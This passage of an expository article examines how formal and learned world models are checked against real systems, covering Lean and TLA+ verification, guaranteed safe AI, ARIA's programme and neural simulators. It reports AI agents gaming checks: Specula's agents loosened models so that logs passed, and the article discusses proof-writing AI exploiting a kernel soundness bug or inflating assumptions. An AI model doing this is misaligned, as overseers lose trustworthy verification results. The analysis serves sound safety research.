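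A similar result came from lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. They proved that decompression exactly restores any input smaller than a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent ran the program on 105 million test inputs in 2026. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. The unverified part that opens archives crashed on a tiny file with a stated content size of several exabytes. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, which all compiled Lean programs depend on. When a file had a stated size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for a header, and the total exceeded the limit of a 64-bit number and wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read the whole file into them.

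In July 2026, a flaw came to light in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) recounts how the kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, and how Brossard used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1. A separately written checker also accepted the false disproof. Lean's developers had a fix available four days after the disproof appeared.

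The trick required an engineered collision between two internal codes, so an honest proof is unlikely to trigger it. The danger is greater when an AI system writes the proof and its developers reward it for getting proofs accepted. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting such flaws.

### How software differs from a car

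Engineers can restart a program from exactly the same state, record its internal variables and run it millions of times overnight, whereas test stops with a real car are slow and wear the brakes.

However, a program behaves the same way on every run only if the engineers control its timing. When several processes run at once, the result may depend on which one finishes first, and logging can change the order. MongoDB's logging code, for example, waited for the next millisecond before each entry so that no two had the same time. CCF's logs came from a test version that ran one server at a time and replaced other parts with simple stand-ins. One stand-in was so crude that it hid the bug in retiring servers until the engineers made it more realistic.

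The program also runs on physical machines. A disk may write half a record before the power fails, a hardware fault may flip a bit, and the time a calculation takes may reveal a secret key. Specifications usually leave such things out. Engineers can imitate some of them in tests, but only the ones they think of. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that runs such tests, among others, and it detects 13 of their 16 bugs.

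### Specifications written by AI systems

AI agents can now do much of the work that made trace validation laborious. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which coding agents read a program, write a TLA+ model and requirements for it, add the logging, and repair the model until the logs pass validation. A complete run took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours.

Trace validation rejects a model that forbids behavior recorded in the logs, but it doesn't reject one that allows behavior the real code can't produce. An agent can make any log pass by loosening the model, just as an engineer could make a braking model conform by allowing any deceleration. The agents tended to do this, so Specula also checks each repaired model against the requirements. In one case, an agent's repair let a server replace the end of its list of changes whenever a message arrived,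 although the real code does this only when those changes conflict with the leader's. The logs passed, but TLC found that a delayed message could delete a committed change in the repaired model.

When TLC finds a violation, the error may be in the model, the requirement or the code. The agents therefore try to reproduce the violation in the real program, adding pauses to force events into the right order. Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, in 48 systems. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 of them, and developers had confirmed 68 by the time of the paper.

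A reproduced bug is real even if the model is poor. But a claim that the program is safe requires the model to match the code, and the number of bugs found doesn't measure how well it matches. If an agent mistakes a real fault for a modelling error and removes it from the model, trace validation reveals the mistake only if the fault appears in a log.

The agents also choose the requirements. For MongoDB, they dropped the textbook rule that committed data must be on disk, because the project's history showed that its developers had deliberately given up this guarantee for speed. That was correct, but similar reasoning could lead agents to mistake a bug for intended behavior. An AI-written requirement may also be empty, or true whatever the system does. *TLA-Prover* (2026) guards against this by altering the requirement and accepting the original only if TLC finds a violation of the altered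 version.

Results depend heavily on the AI models and the checks around them. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 AI models with downloadable weights on writing 26 specifications from plain-language descriptions. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of attempts passed the TLC model checker. The study did not compare the specifications with running code.

TLC usually checks only small cases, such as three servers and a few changes, whereas a proof can cover any number of either. Proofs are still difficult for AI agents. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), agents had to prove a property of a real system's specification or give a counterexample. The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded on 44.3% of the tasks with three attempts at each.

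## World models written by experts or by language models

Guaranteed safe AI, the family of proposals set out by Dalrymple and colleagues, needs a world model that describes every part of the world an AI system can affect in ways that matter for safety. This is broader than a software specification, which describes one program. It also needs a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, which isn't enough to show, for example, that medical advice won't harm the patient.

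The definition also calls for a world model that includes all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximates them conservatively. An over-approximating model allows at least everything that can happen, as conformance relations require.

An appendix restates the definition in symbols. If S is the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations, a world model is a function

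m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

For each state and action, m returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. The distributions represent chance, and the set represents nondeterminism. A model of the car could return one distribution for dry roads and another for wet ones, without assigning a probability to rain, and the verifier would have to consider both. But no symbol in the formal definition stands for the real world, and the definition leaves out the condition about relevant effects, so a system can meet it with a false world model.

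### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the car.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | A neural network trained to brake |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A network that predicts the car's next camera image |
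| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models written by humans | A generator that should rate the textbook braking model as plausible |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A braking model whose limits of 6 and 8 m/s² engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Braking limits derived from the physics of rubber, water and asphalt |
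| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller never commands braking and acceleration together" |

Level 5 removes the question of whether the model matches reality, but it also rules out most claims about outcomes. For example, no controller can stop a car within 50 m in every possible world, because some have icy roads.

Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5. By their own descriptions of the levels, most such models seem to belong at Level 3, because the engineers have audited them but not derived them from physical laws. Models written by language models could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. One system can combine levels, with a rigorous model of its machinery and a weaker one of the people around it.

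To model people, the paper recommends nondeterminism. An accurate and readable model of human behaviour may be impossible, but a model can allow a set of behaviours, and the verifier can check the specification for each one. The set is hard to choose. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 m from the car's path and the model allows a sudden dash at 3 m/s. The pedestrian can be in the path after 0.67 s. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 1 m/s or less. To drive faster past people on the pavement, the car needs a model that excludes some of what they could do, and the proof then depends on people not doing those things.

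### Sound abstraction

Level 4 rests on a relation between a detailed model and a simpler one. Let X be the set of detailed states of the car, which include the temperature of the brake discs and the film of water under each tyre. Let A now be the set of simple states, which consist only of position and speed. The dynamics f : X → ΔX gives the probabilities of the next detailed state, and g : A → ΔA does the same for the simple model. A relation a : X → P(A) assigns to each detailed state the simple states that describe it. The simple model is a sound abstraction if

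f ∘ a ≼ a ∘ g,

where each side reads from left to right. On the left, the detailed system takes a step and a then describes the result. On the right, a describes the starting state and the simple model then takes a step. The condition is that the simple model allows for everything the left side can produce. Without probabilities, ≼ just means that one set of results lies inside the other.

Suppose the car is traveling at 20 m/s and braking. The braking model allows a speed between 19.2 and 19.4 m/s a tenth of a second later. If the detailed state has a wet road, the speed is 19.6 m/s at that point, so the abstraction is unsound. Engineers could repair it by widening the model's range or by restricting X to dry roads.

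If every detailed state has exactly one description, this condition, without probabilities, is the ordinary simulation relation, in which the abstract model can match each step of the detailed one. If a state can have several descriptions, the condition starts from the later state and requires each of its descriptions to be reachable in the abstract model from some description of the earlier state, which explains why Dalrymple and colleagues also call it "reverse simulation". Simulation conformance, as Lützow and colleagues define it, is similar but compares the model's states directly with measured ones, so recordings can refute it but never prove it. Engineers can prove that an abstraction is sound because the abstraction and the detailed model f are both mathematical, but f still has to match reality.

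Dalrymple and colleagues consider this acceptable when f is fundamental physics, since current theories appear completely accurate in some domains and the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. They acknowledge that the computation would be immense. They also point out that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. Similarly, physics may explain how a film of water weakens braking, but someone still has to measure how much water is on the road.

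### How ARIA's programme changed course

Dalrymple was the first director of ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Showing this was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million award for developing the machine-learning part of this workflow. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities would probably arrive "soon by default". The programme redirected the money to mathematical tools for AI agents and people to use. It later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.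 By the time Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, the programme no longer expected developers to keep high-risk AI from being openly available. In her May 2026 thesis, she adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

The programme's £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, also from May 2026, asks teams to build and verify security-critical software in eight-week cycles. They build for six weeks, a separate team attacks the result for a week, and the last week is for review. The cycle includes an attack because the specification may be incomplete and the assumptions about the software's environment may be false. In the call, Ammann's programme argues that the ways to attack a system by "sending bits through wires" are bounded and can in principle be fully described. Such attacks account for an estimated 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. They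 don't include attacks that rely on deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels such as power consumption.

ARIA attributes the change to urgency and to the faster feedback available in information technology. The change also moves the work to a field where engineers can compare models with their target systems unusually well. Physical systems remain a later goal. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are to develop languages in which people and AI systems can "soundly over approximate" many kinds of systems. Such a language makes it possible to state a conservative model precisely, but the model may still omit something that affects the real system, such as rain.

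For scientific models, such as those of climate, epidemics or economies, Ammann writes that the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency", because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. The thesis doesn't define consistency, but in logic it means the absence of contradictions. Checking for it could reveal that two parts of an epidemic model assume different infection rates for the same disease, but not that both rates are wrong.

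### Cheap proofs and expensive assumptions

Proofs used to take the most work. According to the programme's call, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI has since made some proofs much faster to produce. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and the checked version has about 43.1 million lines. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its agents completed in 11 days, although mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

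These theorems are about objects such as finite groups, which are defined mathematically, so no one has to check them against measurements. A proof about a car or a power grid also needs assumptions that are true of the real system, and proving things faster doesn't establish those. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, what people have to trust will mostly be the specifications and assumptions, so her programme funds tools that help people examine both.

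If proofs become easy to produce, the assumptions may even become less reliable. If developers reward an agent only for finished proofs, it can succeed by raising the assumed minimum braking from 4 to 6 m/s², which lets it complete the proof for 50 m. If they reward it only for agreement with recordings, it can loosen the model, as Specula's agents tended to do. Each check limits the cheating that the other allows, so developers need both, with recordings that the agent can't choose or alter.

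### Testing world models from five language models

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models turn plain descriptions into formal world models. Each world model had to be written as a partially observable stochastic game, which lists the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probabilities of what happens next and what each player observes. The researchers wrote a reference model for each of nine simple games. Five language models each tried to model every game three times, which gave 135 world models.

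A program checked that these models ran and were internally coherent, for instance that probabilities added up to 1 and every action led to an existing state. All but one passed, yet only 28 matched the reference exactly.

To measure partial agreement, a program first pairs up the players, states and actions of the two models, so that different names don't matter. It then follows both models for up to three transitions from the start and scores how far they agree on which states follow each action, with what probability, and where the game ends. Dividing this score by the score the reference gets against itself gives the recall R, the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Dividing it by the generated model's score against itself gives the precision P, the share of the generated structure that the reference supports. The final measure is

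F1 = 2RP/(R + P).

In a simplified case where each transition counts equally, a model with all 10 of the reference's transitions and 20 invented ones has R = 1, P = 1/3 and F1 = 0.5. In the experiment, a minority of perfect or nearly perfect models raised the average F1 to 0.366, while the median was 0.178.

| Language model | Recall | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
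| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

All of Claude's models passed the mechanical checks, but they tended to be elaborate. One game had two possible bids and its instructions ruled out inventing others, but one of Claude's models for it had four bids and 101 states, and an F1 of 0.04. The choice of game mattered more than the choice of language model, with average F1 ranging from 0.095 to 0.634 across games. Results also varied between identical requests. All three attempts matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game.

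### What the score leaves open

The score depends on the level of detail as well as accuracy. If an engineer splits the car's braking mode into "gentle" and "hard" braking, the model can still produce the same traces, but its F1 falls because it has more states and transitions than the reference. Djaffal and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to compare models up to bisimulation, which ignores such differences. The comparison also misses any disagreement that appears after the limit of three transitions.

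They tested their scoring on ten hand-written models that should have scored close to 1, but three scored between 0.68 and 0.78. They attribute the lowest score to branching that was finer than the reference's. However, that model had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.53, which by their definitions means it contained less structure than the reference. A second, simpler measure compares collections of structural features, and it gave the five language models averages between 0.52 and 0.82 on the same games. On one game the average was 0.82 by this measure and 0.127 by the main one. The 0.366 figure therefore does not mean the models were 37% correct, but it is good evidence that a model can pass mechanical checks without being faithful.

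F1 also counts additions and omissions equally, but they affect a safety proof differently. Extra possibilities in the surroundings make a proof harder but leave it valid, whereas a missing possibility can make its conclusion false. Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the language models mostly added structure to the games, because recall was higher than precision for all five. But recall averaged only 0.43, so by the same measure more than half of the reference's structure was missing. Split states may account for some of that.

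A world model is also dangerous if it includes actions that the AI system can't take. If the model lets a car swerve where there is really a wall, a verifier can prove that the car always has a way to avoid an obstacle, even when the real car has none. Invented bids are an error of this kind, since a planner might choose one.

Omissions were more common in open-ended situations, such as sharing out scarce resources. Of the 135 world models, 104 passed the mechanical checks. The references for these situations were looser because the researchers derived them from lists of criteria. Four of the five language models had precision between 0.77 and 0.86 but recall only between 0.21 and 0.38. Claude had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.45.

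A third set of 14 scenarios tested the effect of naming a country. In one, a robot handles an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence attached. For the setting "Crowded India", Llama wrote a model with 8 states in which the robot could go from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. For "USA (Native American)", it wrote a chain of 16 states. Djaffal and colleagues generated only one model per condition, so chance may explain part of the difference. Their automated content check hardly detected such changes, and it had passed all 135 game models, including the one with the invented bids.

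The researchers switched off the language models' reasoning for the games, which probably lowered the results. They have not yet had people judge the models or measured how the errors affect plans.

### What "verified" means for world models in code

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a program that encodes the rules for how the world changes. Their system, OpenWorld, accepts the program if it has the required form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking declared invariants (conditions that must always hold). A second language model can also compare the program with the rules. They call an accepted program verified, but state that this doesn't mean its rules are true.

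For the car, the invariants might be that speed is never negative and position never decreases. A program passes these checks whether the car brakes at 7 m/s² or 70 m/s². In the study's example, a small language model with 3 billion parameters wrote programs that all passed, but none was correct in every branch.

The researchers invented three worlds, including a hospital queue, and wrote a correct program for each as a reference. The accepted programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted one step at a time got none completely right. Code has an advantage here because a correct rule stays correct however often the program applies it.

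The experiment shows that language models can translate stated rules into code, but not that a real hospital follows those rules. Schwoebel and colleagues say that their method moves the remaining error into the specification and perception, the step that turns observations into the program's variables. They also warn that a world with subtly wrong rules is a "confidently-wrong teacher" for any AI trained in it.

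### Which conformance methods apply

Dalrymple and colleagues list possible applications of guaranteed safe AI, from translating programs to stabilising the climate. The information that engineers could compare a world model with varies greatly across these applications.

| Application | Recorded traces | Defined output | Repeatable tests | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | As many as needed | The program's results | Yes | The original program |
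| Self-driving car | Many | Positions and speeds | On a test track, not in traffic | Detailed simulations |
| Medical diagnosis and treatment | Many, but incomplete | Symptoms and test results | Not on the same patient in the same state | Models of some organs and diseases |
| Stabilising the climate | One history | Temperature, rainfall and so on | No | Other climate models |

**Comparing traces or reachable sets** works for any model with measurable outputs, whoever wrote it. Engineers can test a medical model's predictions of blood pressure this way, but they can't test a state called "patient trusts the doctor" until they decide how to measure trust.

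Widening the model can correct the size of an error but cannot add a missing cause. If a language model writes a world model that omits an interaction between two drugs, a linear program may attribute the resulting deviations to sensor error, just as it could attribute weak braking on a wet road to a long delay.

**Coverage bounds** need many exchangeable runs, and larger models need more. By the formula 1 − d/(n + 1), where d is the number of adjustable bounds and n is the number of recorded runs, a world model with 1,000 adjustable bounds needs about 100,000 runs for an expected coverage of 99%. A health service might have that many patients, but there is only one climate, and a model written for a single dispute at work may never have a second run.

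Falsifying a world model by testing it against the target system is practical for software and partly for cars. For other systems, engineers can search for differences between world models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases in which two proposed specifications conflict, and the same idea works for world models. Several language models could each write a world model of the same situation. A search program could then look for actions whose predicted consequences differ, and an expert could examine them. The search would miss any error that all the models share, which is a serious risk if the language models learned from similar texts.

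**Model monitors** need only current measurements, so they are also useful in situations that occur only once. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining monitors with a backup system that has fewer requirements and a world model with weaker assumptions. The car on a wet road needs this same arrangement, and the same limits apply. For the climate, a plan's effects might take decades to appear.

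Comparing a world model with a reference, as Djaffal and colleagues did, requires a reference that people already trust. Engineers translating a program can compare the new version with the original. A new situation usually has no trusted model, which is why one has to be generated. High scores on games with references are evidence of the language model's general skill, but the next world model it writes may still be wrong.

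Where none of these methods applies, the remaining check is an expert audit, as at Level 3. An auditor who compares the 101-state game with its instructions can find the forbidden bids, because they are in the model's text. Omissions are harder to find, because the auditor has to think of something that isn't there.

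## World models learned by neural networks

When nobody can write down equations or rules, developers can train a neural network on recordings and use it as the world model. The network receives the observations so far and a proposed action, and predicts what happens next. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several kinds. Video simulators predict the next camera images. Dreamer compresses past observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and predicts how those numbers change. MuZero, which plans moves in games, predicts only what its planner uses, such as the value of a position, and never reconstructs the board.

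Developers use learned world models to compare actions while a machine runs, to train policies (rules that choose actions from observations) on imagined runs, or to evaluate policies before trying them on a real machine. Most of these models are at Level 1 in the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, because nobody can inspect how they work.

### Why conformance is hard to state

Simulation conformance compares a model's states with measured ones, but the numbers in a neural network's hidden state have no predefined physical meaning, such as speed or brake temperature. The hidden state may also lack information that matters for safety. For example, a network trained to predict only a car's travel time may give a wet road and a dry one the same hidden state.

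Researchers often train a probe, a small extra network that reads a physical quantity from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the predictions depend on it. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks to continue chess games and added probes that read the position of the pieces. Training a network and its probe together hardly reduced the number of illegal moves, and predicting moves and reading the position seemed to rely on separate parts of the hidden state.

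The outputs of a learned world model are also hard to check against reality. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a robot simulator that predicts three camera views of 192 by 320 pixels, or about 550,000 numbers per time step. If a network predicts a single image, it will never match the real one exactly, so a check for exact conformance always fails. A network that predicts probabilities usually gives every outcome at least a tiny one, so it conforms to every recording but also allows every crash. Researchers can treat outcomes below some probability as impossible, but the result then depends on the threshold. They can also extract a few quantities from the real and generated images, such as the distance to an obstacle, and compare those, but this relies on the software that measures distance in a generated image.

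Errors also compound, because the network bases each prediction on its own earlier ones. Suppose each step adds an error of at most δ and multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps the error is at most

δ(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

If each step adds an error of at most δ and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the total never exceeds 5δ with L = 0.8 but can reach 187δ after 20 steps with L = 1.2. Contact between objects makes L large, since a millimetre's difference in position can determine whether a gripper closes on a cup or next to it. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a standard scale to measure how different generated images looked from true ones. For its own simulator, the difference roughly doubled when runs grew from 128 to 512 frames.

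### Scoring robots in a learned simulator

Most researchers check only whether policies that do well in the simulator also do well on real robots, which is a weaker requirement than conformance. In one of the largest comparisons, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video model Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras will show after a given movement (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). The policy chooses a movement based on the generated images, the simulator generates the images that follow, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

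The team tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. The team also edited the starting images and rebuilt those scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that performance would drop least when extra toys were on the table and most when the object to pick up was unfamiliar. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it covers only a few kinds of change. In all, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials.

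Edited scenes also exposed dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The team reproduced both behaviours with real props. Using a simulator this way is a form of falsification, but a search that finds nothing is especially weak evidence here, because the simulator has trouble with contact between small objects and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere.

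Other teams made similar comparisons in 2026, among them *PlayWorld*, *ViTacWorld* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026).

| Study | Comparison | Correlation of success rates | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | 18 policies, each with 20 real and 50 simulated runs | 0.88 | Few real runs per policy |
| *ViTacWorld* | 12 pairs of policy and task, each with 50 real and 50 simulated runs | 0.86 | 9 points too low on average, and 26 points off for one pair |
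| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of policy and task | 0.95 | Scores weak policies too high |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies in 90 sessions each | 0.98 | The simulator received each policy's action sequence, so the policies did not react to generated images |

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses this correlation as its main measure of a simulator's quality, but a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a perfect correlation of 1. Adding recordings of failures to *ProWorld*'s training data raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95. But according to the fitted lines, a policy that never succeeds would score 18% before the change and 11% after it. That improvement matters more for safety than the small rise in correlation.

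Learned world models commonly overrate weak policies. Training recordings often come from people demonstrating a task successfully, so the networks see few failures. In the *PlayWorld* experiments, the most common error of networks trained on such demonstrations was predicting success where the real robot failed. Training on 30 hours of a robot playing with objects by itself, which included missed grasps, slips and collisions, gave better predictions. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both simulators it tested made tasks easier than they really were. Some of the simulators in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked the worse of two policies higher.

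Giving part of the hidden state an agreed physical meaning helps a world model match reality. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding measurements of the physical state to a simulator's training data raised its average correlation with real outcomes from 0.60 to 0.89 across four tasks.

Part of the disagreement comes from sampling error in the real trials. With 20 runs and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Rare accidents are a bigger problem, because fifty runs have only a 5% chance of including a failure that happens once in a thousand runs. None of these comparisons therefore shows how well the simulators predict such failures.

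### Tests of the state structure

A network can predict the next step almost perfectly without tracking the current state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

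Vafa and colleagues test a network's world model by comparing whole continuations. The network should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. If two sequences lead to different states, it should allow at least one continuation after one sequence but not the other, though that continuation may be many steps long. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were legal. They then compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination. The network trained on shortest routes allowed the same continuations for only 10% of these pairs, and one trained on random walks did so for 50%.

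To see whether this mattered, they introduced detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn the network had rated lowest. Without detours, 99% of the routes from the shortest-route network were valid. This fell to 66% when each turn had a 1% chance of being a detour, and to 6% when the chance was 10%. Routes from the network trained on random walks stayed valid far more often, presumably because its training data contained many more ways of reaching each intersection.

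A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

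A requirement about a planet's position could still carry over for solar systems like those in the training data, because this result does not make the orbit predictions wrong. But there is little reason to trust the network elsewhere, whereas engineers can apply Newton's law to a spacecraft whose motion has never been recorded. These networks were also small by current standards and learned from a single kind of data, so the results are weak evidence of how well far larger networks would do.

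### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A network that passes random tests can still fail when a planner uses it to search for the best plan, because the search favours plans whose value the network overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are equally good in reality, and the network's prediction of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which is the one with the largest error in the positive direction.

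All 100 errors are below mσ with probability Φ(m)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(m) is the probability that any given error is. That probability is one half when Φ(m) = 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.9931, so the largest error has a median of about 2.46σ, and its mean is slightly higher, at about 2.51σ. If every plan actually stops the car 3 m before the obstacle and σ is 2 m, the plan that looks best appears to stop it 8 m short on average. With 10,000 plans, the mean largest error rises to 3.85σ and the apparent margin to 10.7 m.

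Searching can still find a better plan than choosing at random would, though on average the plan will be worse than predicted. If the plans' true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, the plan chosen from 100 is overrated by 2.51σ²/√(σ² + s²) on average, and its true value is on average 2.51s²/√(σ² + s²) above the average plan's.

Rare, large errors in a learned world model are especially harmful when a planner uses the model to choose the best plan. Suppose the network is accurate for 99.9% of plans but predicts a perfect outcome for the other 0.1%, which end in a crash. Tests on random plans will correctly show coverage of about 99.9%. But if a planner compares 5,000 random plans, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them will end in a crash, and the planner will choose such a plan because its predicted outcome is perfect. The coverage bounds remain valid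 for random plans but don't apply to the chosen one. Engineers can get a valid bound for the chosen plan by settling on it first and then testing it on new real runs.

Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiment shows how much the choice of test matters. On ordinary test games, their networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. The researchers then had each network play black from 1,000 openings. A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when white played the network's own preferred moves, in 67% when white moved at random, and in 97% when white chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable.

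A network is sound if it always continues legally, and none of the 24 networks was sound. Soundness is the reverse of conformance, because a sound model can omit behavior that is possible in reality but cannot add behavior that is impossible. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result that learning a model without additions or omissions from examples alone is impossible in general, even for simple formal languages. Later work showed that soundness alone is achievable in theory, but a sound model may still omit the wet road.

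Training a robot policy inside a learned simulator is a search of the same kind. In the *PlayWorld* experiments, moderate training in the simulator improved real success rates by up to 65%. Prolonged training could raise the simulated score but lower real success, because the policy came to rely on small errors in predicted depth or contact. Some policies learned nonsensical actions but still worked well, because those actions were for imagined situations that never arose in reality.

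Jiang and colleagues saw the simulated success rate keep rising while success in the test environment lagged behind. They then collected 1,000 runs from the improved policy and retrained the simulator on them. Policies trained this way succeeded on average 82.5% of the time on two sets of tasks, compared with 77.5% when the 1,000 extra runs came from the original policy. The data therefore has to come from the situations the new policy reaches, and these change again with the next round of training.

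### From one-step error to a whole run

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, bounds how much a model's one-step errors can add up over a whole run. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's probability of any event in the next step is within ε of the true probability. Then, for any policy, the model's probability of a crash within n steps is within nε of the true probability.

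This follows from comparing a model run with a real run that starts in the same state. While the two runs agree, their random outcomes can be paired so that the runs diverge at the next step with probability at most ε. Over n steps, they diverge with probability at most nε. Only runs that have diverged can differ in whether they crash, so the crash probabilities also differ by at most nε. With ten steps a second and ε = 10⁻⁵, the difference over ten seconds is at most 0.1 percentage points.

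The bound for a total score grows faster, because runs that diverge early can differ at every later step. If each step's state earns between 0 and 1 point, the expected totals differ by at most εn(n − 1)/2. A planner that picks the best policy in the model may overestimate that policy's total by this much and underestimate the truly best policy's total by the same amount, so its choice earns at most εn(n − 1) fewer expected points than the best policy.

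The lemma covers optimised policies only because ε bounds the model's error in every state. Developers can't measure the error in every state, so they measure the average error over recorded situations. A version of the lemma works with averages, but the average must be over the situations that the new policy reaches in reality. Suppose the model is perfect on dry roads and completely wrong on wet ones, and 1% of the recorded steps are on a wet road. The average error in the recordings is 0.01. If the optimised policy takes a shortcut that is always wet, the model's average error on that shortcut is 1.

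If the new policy reaches no situation more than C times as often as the recordings do, its average error is at most C times the measured error. If it reaches a situation that the recordings don't contain, no such C exists. For video, the lemma is of little use even in situations that the recordings do contain, because almost any small flaw in a generated image distinguishes it from a real one, which makes ε close to 1. Developers have to apply the lemma to a few quantities extracted from the video instead.

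### Measured errors and cautious predictions

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes making the measured error part of the model. A neural network groups observations into abstract states that a model checker can analyse. Developers measure how far the abstract model's predictions differ from what happens, and use this error to bound how far a verified property may differ in reality. The bound depends on the policy that produced the measurements.

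In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot in a warehouse learns in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange describes current estimates of the model's error as conservative and often static. His paper, a research agenda, proposes updating them as the robot learns, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified.

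A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one under all of them. The guarantee is relative to the old policy, so if the old policy crashes in 1% of runs, the new one may too. The established methods also need a lot of data and work mainly for small, finite problems.

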